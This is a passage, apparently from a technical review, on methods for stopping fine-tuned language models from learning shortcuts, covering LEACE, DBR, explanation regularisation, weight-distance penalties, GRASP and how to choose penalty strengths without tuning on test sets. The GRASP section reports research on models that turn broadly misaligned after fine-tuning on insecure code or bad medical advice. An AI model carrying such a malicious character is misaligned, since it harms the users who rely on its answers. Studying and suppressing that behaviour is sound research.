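After the edit, both groups have the same average hidden state, so no linear classifier fitted to the edited states can predict the shortcut better than one that ignores its input. Among all linear edits with this guarantee, LEACE changes the hidden states the least, measured by average squared distance. Adversarial removal has no such guarantee, as the retrained classifier on SNLI showed.

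The CDRE angle does not account for the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Two directions at right angles can still carry correlated information if the hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. LEACE removes this correlation directly.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so layers above the edit may still recover the shortcut. Training the encoder further can also bring the information back unless the edit stays in place and is updated. Like the penalties, LEACE needs labels for the shortcut, but only on enough examples to estimate the averages and the covariance.

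Removing δ can also erase information that the task needs. If most examples with the shortcut have the same label, δ reflects the difference between the labels as well as the shortcut. Estimating δ on data where the shortcut and the label are unrelated avoids this, but the training set often lacks such data. Even with a perfect estimate, complete removal is the wrong goal for a feature that the task needs in combination with others, as Joshi and colleagues argue for word overlap. With a penalty, one can at least lower λ to keep part of the feature.

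## Penalties on input sensitivity and on departure from the pretrained model

Most of the penalties described so far need a label for the shortcut or a bias-only model of it. Two other families of penalty need less information. One raises the loss when removing a suspect word changes the model's prediction a lot. The other raises the loss when fine-tuning moves the model far from its pretrained state, on the theory that a model can't have learned the shortcuts in the fine-tuning labels before seeing those labels.

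### Masking the words a model relies on

*DBR*, short for "divergence-based regularisation", trains BERT to make nearly the same prediction with and without the three words that influence it most. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT with the ordinary loss.
2. Score every word in each training example with *integrated gradients*. This technique starts from an input whose word vectors are all zero, moves it in small steps to the real input, and adds up how strongly each word affects the probability of the correct label along the way.
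3. Take the three highest-scoring words. Train a small network to predict the label from these words alone, and use the variance of its label probabilities to measure how much the example looks like one that a shortcut can solve. Rescale this measure within each batch so that it runs from 0 to 1.
4. Train the main model. In each epoch, blank out the three words with a probability equal to the rescaled measure, and minimise

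L = L_task + λ · JSD(p, q)

Here p is the model's output for the original text and q is its output for the text with the blanks. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far both outputs are from their average, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_k · log(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k · log(q_k / m_k)

Suppose the model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on the original text and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the words blanked out. The averages are 0.7, 0.175 and 0.125. The two sums are 0.118 and 0.087, so the divergence is about 0.103 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero for identical outputs and can't exceed 0.693. With the MNLI setting, λ = 1.5, the penalty is 0.154. If the first label is correct, the cross-entropy on the original text is 0.105, so the penalty adds more to the loss than the cross-entropy does.

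| Training | MNLI | HANS | MNLI-hard | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.5% | 62.4% | 77.0% | 85.6% | 55.1% | 63.1% |
| DBR, always masking | 83.9% | 67.4% | 78.0% | 85.4% | 55.1% | 64.9% |
| DBR, masking by probability | 84.5% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 86.4% | 59.2% | 66.4% |

A gain of 6.2 points on HANS with no loss on MNLI is a better trade-off than most of the bias-only methods achieve. But the figures include no measure of spread, and HANS scores vary a lot from run to run. On FEVER, a 2023 method called DCT did better on all three test sets. DBR also improved on PAWS, though by less than several older methods.

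The gain on HANS is a little surprising, because the overlap shortcut isn't tied to any particular word. But blanking out a word in one sentence breaks its match with the other sentence, which probably teaches the model not to treat full overlap as decisive.

### When the important words are the evidence

Integrated gradients finds the words that influence the prediction, and in a good model those are the words that should influence it. *DBR* acknowledges this with the example of a film review that calls the film "excellent". The same problem affects its main illustration, in which the premise is "well it's been very interesting" and the hypothesis is "It has been very intriguing". DBR blanks out "interesting", "intriguing" and one "very", which makes it impossible to tell whether the premise entails the hypothesis, yet the penalty still pushes the model to give the same answer as before.

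The model can reduce the divergence by becoming less confident on the full text, which is often harmless. The penalised BERT was less confident than the ordinary one on the challenge sets. The model can also become more confident on the text with blanks, but it is then guessing from the remaining text, which may include other shortcuts.

Masking by probability should protect genuine evidence, because it mostly leaves an example alone unless three words are enough to reveal the label. But the measure it relies on is doubtful. The small network was right on 97% of held-out MNLI training examples after learning from only 2,000. BERT reads both sentences in full and gets 84.5% on new pairs, so three words can hardly contain that much information. More likely, the network read the answer from BERT's internal vectors for those words, since BERT had already trained on the same examples and the words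 were chosen partly by using the correct label. The rescaling is also relative to the batch, so the example with the highest variance always loses its three words and the one with the lowest never does, however suspicious either of them is.

Masking by probability clearly beats masking every time, perhaps partly because it masks less. Both versions penalise the model for using words such as "not", which Joshi, Pan and He count as necessary to the task. Among the words DBR selected, "not", "no" and "never" were the most strongly associated with the contradiction label.

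### Matching human explanations

People can also tell the model which words matter. *Explanation regularisation* adds a penalty on the difference between the words a model appears to use and the words a person would use:

L = L_task + λ · Φ(r, h)

The vector r contains a score for each word's influence on the prediction, and h contains 1 for words that an annotator marked as reasons for the label and 0 for the rest. A common choice for r is the last layer's attention to each word. Another is "input times gradient", which multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the label's score. Instead of annotating every example, one can supply a word list. If the listed words are marked 0, the method penalises the model for relying on them as a shortcut.

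*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compares six versions of Φ. The simplest averages the squared differences between r and h. The most lenient, *order loss*, only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones. If a marked word scores 0.3 and the highest unmarked word scores 0.4, the marked word adds (0.3/0.4 − 1)² = 0.0625 to the loss. If the marked word scored 0.5, it would add nothing. Order loss suits careless annotations because the model doesn't have to push every marked word's score towards 1.

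The tests covered two tasks and six datasets. They included datasets from other sources, "contrast sets" in which small edits change the right answer, and sentences built from templates. The penalty made little difference on the original benchmarks but sometimes produced large gains on other test sets. The best Φ depended on the task. Annotating only a small part of the training set helped, and time spent marking words improved out-of-distribution results more than the same time spent labelling new examples.

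The usual explanation for these gains is that the model has learned to rely on the right words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a RoBERTa-based model on SST-2 with 15 random seeds per setting and evaluated it on four other sets of reviews. They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

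| Training on SST-2 | SST-2 test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Strict limit on attention across all layers | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

The penalty on last-layer attention helped on all four outside datasets, but only the gain on Yelp exceeded two standard errors. Much of the average improvement came from having fewer bad runs. On Movies, the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4.

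The penalty did make last-layer attention resemble the human annotations. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6. But it barely changed when measured with DecompX, an attribution method that traces influence through every layer (58.5 before and 58.4 after). By the last layer, information from each word has spread to other positions, so the model can attend to the annotated words there while still using what earlier layers collected from the others.

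To close this loophole, Ferreira and colleagues replaced λ with a hard limit on the explanation loss and applied it to attention combined across all layers. Agreement measured by DecompX then rose to 76.9, so the model was relying more on the marked words. But it got worse on every test set, including SST-2 (last row of the table). Greater reliance on the marked words therefore probably doesn't explain the out-of-distribution gains. The annotations may be part of the problem, since those for SST-2 came from a heuristic.

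DBR is less vulnerable to this kind of evasion because blanking out a word removes it from every layer. Its penalty measures the change in output directly and uses attributions only to choose which words to blank out.

### Describing the shortcut in plain language

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, state the intended rule and the shortcut as instructions and build the loss from both:

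L = L₀ + λ · (L₊ − γ · L₋)

L₀ is the ordinary loss on the correct answer. L₊ is the loss on the same answer when the prompt begins with a correct instruction, and L₋ is the loss when it begins with a misleading one. Subtracting L₋ penalises a low loss on the correct answer when the prompt tells the model to use the shortcut. Test prompts omit these instructions. Gao and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and chose λ from 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

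They first tested the method on 200 arithmetic examples that fit both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". The instruction specified which number to use but not what to do with it. On new pairs that separate the rules, such as 17 and 5, Llama 3.1 8B followed the intended rule at least 96% of the time in all four versions of the task. When they flipped the sign of the last term, so that training rewarded the right answer under every instruction, accuracy ranged from 60% to 96%, so subtracting that term contributes something beyond the extra text.

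The results on HANS are more modest. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a small subset of MNLI:

| Model and training | MNLI, matched | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary loss | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction losses | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary loss | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with instruction losses | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

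These models are about 70 times the size of BERT and much better at MNLI, but they still get about half or more of the non-entailments wrong.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models on medical case descriptions that included a suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. They then tested each model on cases with no suggestion and on the same cases with a wrong one. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 37.0% after ordinary training and from 68.2% to 45.2% with the instruction losses. Simply putting the correct instruction in front of each training example gave 64.0% and 43.7%. The model trained with the instruction losses was therefore more accurate on both tests, but it relied more on the suggestion, since its accuracy fell by 23 points rather than 20.

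L₋ has no upper limit, so a model could in principle reduce the total loss indefinitely by getting worse under the misleading instruction. The small γ and a cap on the size of each gradient step slow this down but don't remove the incentive.

### Staying close to the pretrained weights

The second family of penalties is based on the idea that shortcut learning is a kind of forgetting. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task, in which RoBERTa-large fills the gap between the premise and the hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The model can attempt this before any fine-tuning, so comparing its performance before and after shows what fine-tuning adds and what it destroys.

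With more training examples, accuracy rose on MNLI but fell on HANS. Median accuracy dropped below 10% on the HANS non-entailments that reuse the premise's words in a different order. Extra passes over the same examples made little difference after the initial drop, so the decline seems to depend more on the amount of data than on the length of training.

Their remedy penalises the squared distance between the current weights θ and the pretrained weights θ*:

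L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, which protects each weight according to its importance for an earlier task. Estimating that importance would require the pretraining data, so the simplified version protects all weights equally. With λ = 5,000, α rises from near 0 towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. In a run of 1,000 steps, the multiplier on the squared distance would fall from about 2,500 to 45. The penalty therefore keeps the weights close to their pretrained values at first, and the task loss gradually comes to dominate.

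The table gives the median results with 512 examples per label. Scramble is a challenge set of pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the two people swapped. The Quora and PAWS figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracies.

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
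| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Weight-distance penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Lowest 18 of 24 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

The penalty recovers about two-thirds of what fine-tuning lost on HANS and roughly a third of the loss on PAWS and Scramble, but lowers scores on the original benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Freezing layers, a cruder way to limit change, lowered the original benchmark scores more and also lowered performance on Scramble.

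A weight-distance penalty applies to useful and harmful changes alike. It helps when the model can learn the task with small changes but needs larger ones to learn the shortcut. It can't be expected to raise the model's challenge-set score far above its starting point, which was only 62.6 on HANS. The advantage peaked at around 32 examples per label.

### Keeping words near their old neighbours

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how a word's representation changes when the word becomes a shortcut. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They also filtered CivilComments so that every comment containing "people" was labelled toxic.

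Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in RoBERTa's representation space included "film", "music" and "picture". After fine-tuning on biased reviews, they included "flawed" and "disappointing". The model had learned to associate "movie" with negative sentiment. To measure this change, Chew and colleagues took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, ran them through a classifier trained on unbiased data, and averaged the change in the predicted probability of the positive class. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the biased reviews and 0.09 after training on unbiased ones. "Film", which had no artificial link to either label, scored 0.03 both times.

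They tried two penalties. One adds up the cosine distance between each word's current and pretrained representations, and the other is the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights, as in the few-shot experiments. The table shows accuracy on test data with the same bias and on unbiased examples that contain at least one of the chosen words.

| Training | Amazon, biased | Amazon, unbiased | Comments, biased | Comments, unbiased |
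|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Pretrained model frozen, new classifier only | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on representations | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Ordinary loss, unbiased training data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The penalty on weights closes at least 90% of the gap between biased and unbiased training, far more than the same kind of penalty achieved on HANS. The difference between the shortcuts probably explains this. "Movie" already has a neutral meaning in the pretrained model, and reviews without the word still teach the model about sentiment, so the penalty only has to keep that meaning from changing. To ignore word overlap on HANS, the model has to work out who did what to whom, and staying close to the pretrained weights doesn't teach it to do that.

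The penalty on weights also outperformed the one on representations, even though the idea for the remedy came from observing that representations moved. Chew and colleagues found smaller accuracy gaps with RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 than with BERT, as expected if the protection comes from the pretrained model. Penalising departure from that model also protects any bias it learned in pretraining.

### GRASP

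A weight-distance penalty resists change in every direction. GRASP, the method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, blocks only one direction in each weight matrix, and blocks it completely. The method uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way. Call the resulting change in a weight matrix ΔW.
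2. Apply singular value decomposition to ΔW and keep only the largest component. This consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length 1.
3. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along this component:

g ← g − (uᵀgv) · uvᵀ

If u and v both point along the first axis, this sets the top-left entry of g to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. To a first approximation, uᵀWv then keeps its pretrained value throughout training. GRASP has no λ to set. Unlike LEACE, it leaves the pretrained model's use of the shortcut intact and only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it.

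Nothing in the procedure identifies the largest component as spurious. That depends on three assumptions: the spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction on every training example, the task pushes them in many different directions, and the spurious push is much the stronger because the pretrained model didn't expect the factor. Let a be the average size of the spurious push, t the size of the average task push and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. The overlap between the component that GRASP finds and the true spurious one is then at least

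1 − 2t / (a√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

If the task push is a fifth as large as the spurious push and spreads over 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.92 in a large dataset. A more varied task raises this bound, but more data doesn't.

| Fine-tuning data and model | Unwanted behaviour, ordinary loss | Unwanted behaviour, GRASP | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, GRASP |
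|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32 billion parameters | 4.0% of answers misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | 2.7% of answers misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5 billion | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

In the first two rows, the task score measures how well the model learned what the fine-tuning data teach, which is to write code with security flaws or to give subtly wrong medical advice. The spurious factor is the malicious character that the model also picks up from the data and then shows in answers about other subjects. In the code experiment, when the researchers included incoherent answers, 59.1% of the ordinary model's answers counted as misaligned, and GRASP's figure was still zero.

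GRASP did less well when it found the direction using labelled answers. The misalignment rate was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, possibly because the model had learned another way to express the same character. With the unlabelled direction, the rate was still zero after three passes.

The medical result is based on small numbers. Each model gave 800 answers, and the fivefold reduction was from about 20 misaligned answers to about four. Suppressing the same direction in the hidden states at test time lowered the misaligned rate to 0.3%, but the model then refused 65 of the 800 questions and its task score dropped to 1.18.

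In the third experiment, fine-tuning on posts from Reddit raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP undid a little over half of the increase. The financial advice was also better with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning, but both made it much worse than the original model's, which scored 1.69 on the same measure. GRASP may have scored better here only because it changed the model less. Comparing it with a weight-distance penalty or a randomly chosen direction would have helped to test this explanation, but the experiments include neither. In the code experiment, a smaller overall change can't be the whole explanation, since the model learned the task almost as well as it did without GRASP.

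### Largest component or smallest?

GRASP removes the largest component of the weight change to get rid of the spurious factor. Sun and Troitskii's truncation method in *Shortcuts in the Tail* has the same purpose but keeps the largest components and discards the rest, so the two approaches appear to contradict each other.

Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned three models, with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and Quora. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they looked for the amount of truncation that most reduced the accuracy gap between groups while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The best settings kept 5% to 20% of the components and reduced the gap by 23% to 68%. The headline figure of a fivefold reduction on CivilComments doesn't fit these results, because the largest reduction, 68%, is about threefold. The method needs no labels to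 run, but choosing the best setting this way requires knowing which group each evaluation example belongs to.

Differences in the kind of shortcut could explain much of the disagreement. The malicious character in the insecure-code data is present in every example and always pushes the model the same way. An identity term appears in only some of the comments in CivilComments, and many comments that contain one aren't toxic, so its push is weaker and less consistent. The tasks also differ, because writing code or giving medical advice draws on many separate skills, as GRASP assumes, while labelling comments "toxic" or "non-toxic" is the same single decision each time. In that case the task itself may well produce the largest component, and GRASP would then remove the task's component and keep the shortcut's.

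One of Sun and Troitskii's own experiments supports this account. They put a marker in front of every negative film review and no positive one, so the marker predicted the label perfectly. After fine-tuning, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 88% to 51%. Keeping the top 20% of components reduced the gap between groups by only about 24%, so most of the shortcut was still in the part they kept. The gap closed almost completely only when they kept 5%, which brought accuracy back to 87%. By then, truncation had undone nearly all of the fine-tuning, which is compatible with the shortcut being in the large components.

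The fine-tuning methods also differ. GRASP's experiments used LoRA, and in the two where the researchers measured the components of the weight change, the largest accounted for 60% and 63% of its squared size. Sun and Troitskii updated all the weights, and needed about three-quarters of the components to account for 90% of the squared size. When they tried LoRA on CivilComments, it didn't reduce the gap at comparable accuracy. They suspect that a tight limit on the number of components forces the task and the shortcut to share them. The training method could therefore explain part of the disagreement, regardless of the shortcut.

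The two papers also use "largest" differently. In a matrix with 1,000 components, GRASP removes the largest one, while truncation keeps the largest 50 to 200. If a strong, consistent factor occupied the first component and weaker shortcuts occupied the last 800, each method would miss what the other removes. Sun and Troitskii also acknowledge that some of their improvement may come from moving the model back towards its pretrained state, as a weight-distance penalty does, rather than from cleanly separating the task from the shortcut.

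Nobody has yet run both methods on the same model and data. Anyone who has a fine-tuned model and its original weights can do a rough check with little compute by subtracting the largest component in one test, discarding the small components in another, and measuring reliance on the spurious feature and task accuracy each time. If removing the largest component destroys task accuracy, GRASP is the wrong choice for that dataset.

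## Setting the penalty strength and choosing the checkpoint

GRASP has no λ to set, but most other penalties do, and the usual way of choosing it fails here. Normally, one trains a model at each of several values of λ and keeps the one that scores highest on held-out validation data from the same distribution as the training data. A shortcut is as useful on that data as it was in training, so this method tends to select a λ at or near zero. In the earlier worked example, it would select the model that follows the shortcut, which scores 90%, over the one that ignores it, which scores 80%.

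The original benchmark would still be a safe guide if accuracy on it rose and fell with accuracy on other test sets. Several studies have found that it usually does, but *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which one rises as the other falls. This is more likely on datasets with a strong shortcut.

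Choosing λ on the challenge set makes that set part of training, so its score is no longer a fair test. If five settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be 2.3 points above the true accuracy on average. With twenty such settings, it will be 3.7 points above.

Most challenge sets have no development split, so Utama and colleagues could not tune learned-mixin, a method in which the main model learns how much weight to give the bias-only model. They left its entropy penalty at the default weight, which is 0.03 for MNLI. With a bias-only model for word overlap, learned-mixin lost little accuracy on MNLI. With one for hypothesis-only cues, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.5%. On FEVER, accuracy fell by 2.7 points, and it rose by only 0.5 points on the second version of FEVER-Symmetric. Learned-mixin's poor results in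 that comparison may therefore be partly due to the untuned penalty weight.

Confidence regularisation has no such weight, which Utama and colleagues count as an advantage. But a method without a λ still has a strength, which its designers have fixed for every dataset. On Quora, that strength left most training targets close to uniform.

### Three rules, three settings

The scores in this table are invented.

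| λ | Original benchmark | Challenge set | Other distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 84.3% | 63.0% | 70.4% |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 66.0% | 70.9% |
| 1 | 82.1% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 72.0% | 67.2% |

Choosing the λ with the highest score on the original benchmark gives λ = 0. Choosing the λ with the highest score on the challenge set gives λ = 3, and a researcher could then report a 12-point gain for a model that is worse than the baseline on both of the other tests. Choosing the largest λ that lowers the original benchmark score by at most one point gives λ = 0.3.

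None of them selects λ = 1, which performs best on the other distribution. Choosing λ by the results in that column would select it, but the independent test would then need a different dataset.

### What each rule needs

Five rules avoid selecting on the target challenge set.

| Rule | Data needed | What leaks into the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on shortcut-balanced validation data | Held-out training examples marked for the shortcut, with enough that break it | The definition of the shortcut |
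| Highest worst-group validation accuracy | The shortcut's value for every validation example | The groups, which are often the same ones as in the final test |
| Smallest change in prediction on edited pairs | Texts with and without the feature that have the same correct answer | The edits, including any quirks of the model that wrote them |
| The λ that worked against a different shortcut | A second shortcut with its own penalty and challenge set | The second challenge set, and the first one too if they overlap |
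| Largest λ within a fixed loss of in-distribution accuracy | Ordinary validation data | Nothing, unless someone adjusts the limit after seeing the results |

**Balanced validation data.** One can balance the data by discarding examples or by giving each example a weight:

w(y, a) = P(y) · P(a) / P(y, a)

Here y is the label and a is the value of the shortcut. In the worked example, the weight is 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0.25/0.05, or 5, where it doesn't. With these weights, the model that follows the shortcut scores 50% and the one that ignores it scores 80%, so the one that ignores it is selected. The weighted estimate is noisier, since 1,000 examples weighted this way are worth only about 360 ordinary ones.

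Real data may not contain enough exceptions to a shortcut. MNLI has only 261 training pairs with full word overlap and no entailment. Holding out a tenth of them gives 26 pairs, on which accuracy has a standard error of up to ten points. A model could also get about half of the 261 right with the negation shortcut. A looser definition of overlap gives more exceptions, but it describes a weaker shortcut.

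Selecting by worst-group accuracy is noisy when a group is small. Ravuru and Srivastava divided MNLI's matched development set into six groups by label and negation. The hardest group, neutral pairs with a negation, has 87 examples, so each example changes its accuracy by about 1.1 points. With RoBERTa, three debiasing methods tied for the highest accuracy on this group, at 77.01%.

With BERT, the ranking depended on the test. SCER had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 73.9%, but product of experts with group balancing reached 73.2%, a gap of less than one example. On HANS, product of experts with group balancing scored 65.0% and SCER 59.6%. Ravuru and Srivastava give more weight to HANS because their methods targeted negation, among other features, and negation also defines the groups.

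**Edited pairs.** Ravuru and Srivastava kept their edited texts out of debiasing training so that they could use them to measure reliance afterwards. Their results show why reliance can't be the only criterion. Retraining just BERT's final layer on balanced groups reduced the average shift in its predictions by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts, but the model lost 3.4 points on MNLI and its worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Choosing the model with the smallest shift therefore needs a minimum accuracy, since a model that gives every input the same answer would have no shift.

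Researchers can avoid using HANS to choose λ by tuning it against hypothesis-only cues and then using the same value against word overlap, but this assumes that one value suits both shortcuts. The learned-mixin results give some reason to doubt that, since the same default weight was nearly harmless for one shortcut but lowered the score by almost four points for the other. The two penalties may also be on different scales, in which case the same λ would penalise one shortcut more strongly than the other.

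**A fixed limit** takes the least work to apply, but the data give no basis for choosing its value. In the worked example, a one-point limit would reject the perfect penalty, which lowers the score by ten points. A fixed limit makes more sense where the text nearly always determines the answer.

Balanced validation data is the best of these options when there are enough exceptions, because it measures accuracy on the task when the shortcut doesn't help. The fixed limit works well as a second condition, and as a fallback when exceptions are scarce.

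### Choosing the checkpoint

Training usually saves several checkpoints of each model. Five values of λ with ten checkpoints each give 50 models to choose from, so even in a search that looks small, the best score can owe a lot to luck.

Early stopping on the original benchmark has the same bias as choosing λ there. It can also end training before a penalty has had time to work. An early checkpoint doesn't necessarily rely less on a shortcut, because BERT can learn the shortcut early in training.

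Another option is to choose by the penalised loss, L_task + λP, on validation data. This can compare checkpoints trained with the same fixed λ, but not different values of λ. If P is never negative, raising λ can't lower the smallest achievable loss, so the comparison favours λ = 0 again. It also can't compare checkpoints from the same run if λ changes during training, as in the weight-distance penalty for few-shot fine-tuning.

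The simplest solution is to train every model for the same number of steps and keep the last checkpoint. This loses some accuracy if a model overfits near the end, but it avoids selecting a checkpoint for each model and treats all values of λ alike.

### When the test becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argue that this had happened to VQA-CP, a test of visual question answering. Its builders grouped questions into 65 types by their opening words, then split the data so that each type has different common answers in training and in the test. For example, if "yes" is the usual answer in training, "no" tends to be the usual one in the test.

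The split roughly reverses the training correlation, so a method can score well by reversing that correlation in its answers. Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed this with a program that uses only the question type, not the image or the rest of the question. It picks a random answer for that type, favouring answers that were rare in training. It answered 83.3% of the yes/no questions and 49.3% of the number questions correctly, compared with 72.8% and 31.1% for the best published methods in their comparison.

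They also found that most published methods were tuned on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. To see how this tuning affects a penalty, they paired training questions with random images and penalised the model for still giving the original answer a high probability. They measured in-domain accuracy on 8,000 examples held out from training.

| Penalty strength | In-domain accuracy | Test, all questions | Test, yes/no | Test, other answers |
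|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| λ = 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| λ = 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% |

These real results have the same pattern as the invented ones. In-domain accuracy is highest with no penalty, overall test accuracy is highest at λ = 12, and accuracy in the last column is highest at λ = 5. That column covers questions whose answer is neither yes or no nor a number, which are much harder to get right by reversing the training frequencies. The gain there is only two points, while in-domain accuracy falls by more than five.

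Researchers often missed this loss because they measured in-domain accuracy on a second copy of the model, retrained on a more balanced dataset. Measured that way, the losses were only 0.7 points at λ = 5 and 2.7 points at λ = 12. Researchers should evaluate the same trained model on both test sets, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with MNLI and HANS.

At least part of the criticism in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) applies well beyond visual question answering. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer endorsed the analysis and recommended acceptance, but predicted a narrow audience.

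Predicting the opposite of the shortcut helps a model less on HANS as a whole, because the shortcut is uninformative there. In the worked example, a model that always does this scores 90% on a test that reverses the shortcut but only 50% on one that makes it uninformative. The HANS non-entailments on their own do reverse the shortcut, so a model can score well on them by rarely predicting entailment.

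The complaint about methods designed around the test also applies to HANS. The inputs to Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's overlap model nearly describe how McCoy and colleagues built HANS. That is legitimate if the aim is to remove this one shortcut, but a gain on HANS is then little evidence about shortcuts that nobody has described. Product of experts partly answers the complaint, because it reached a similar HANS score with a weak model that had no overlap features, but the researchers still knew which test the model would face.

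### When the selection rule picks the winner

The choice of rule can also decide which method looks best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each with data from several sources, or domains. They trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. They tried each method with 20 random settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

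They chose among the settings in three ways. The first used validation data from the training domains. The second held out one training domain at a time and averaged the results. The third used validation data from the test domain, and they call this method an "oracle" because a real user wouldn't have that data. To limit how much the test domain could influence the choice, they checked each of the 20 settings on that data only once and didn't allow early stopping.

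The table compares ordinary training with IRM. In the coloured-digits dataset, colour is a planted shortcut whose link to the label changes between domains.

| Selection rule | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training domain held out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
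| Test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM came eighth of nine on average with the first rule and second with the oracle. The coloured digits account for most of this change, and on the other six datasets IRM's average was lower than ordinary training's under both rules. But the coloured digits are also the dataset most like the problem of a known shortcut. On that dataset, some IRM settings worked much better than ordinary training, but validation on the training domains did not find them.

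Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They also warn against comparing a method tuned with the oracle to a baseline tuned without it. On the coloured digits, such a comparison would raise IRM's lead from 11.7 points to 18.2.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's other main result is that no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average when both used the same selection rule. This also held when they expanded the comparison to fourteen methods for the published version. It doesn't establish whether the same is true for language models, because six of the seven datasets have no planted shortcut and most of the methods don't target one.

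Researchers disagree about which selection rule is best. In these experiments, validating on the training domains usually led to better models than holding out a domain. Other researchers later studied linear classifiers on fixed pretrained features and concluded that holding out a domain is better, because how well a model transfers depends on its complexity. Neither rule clearly solves the problem for MNLI, where a held-out genre would probably have the same shortcuts as the rest.

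### An L1 penalty that depended on the seed

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that a careful search over penalty strengths can still give an unreliable result. They tested a standard recipe for retraining a model's final layer, or head, which freezes the encoder and fits a new head to data balanced across groups. The recipe uses an *L1 penalty*, which adds the absolute values of the head's weights to the loss and pushes many of them to exactly zero. It searches over nine strengths, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ in powers of ten, and combines 20 fits on resampled data.

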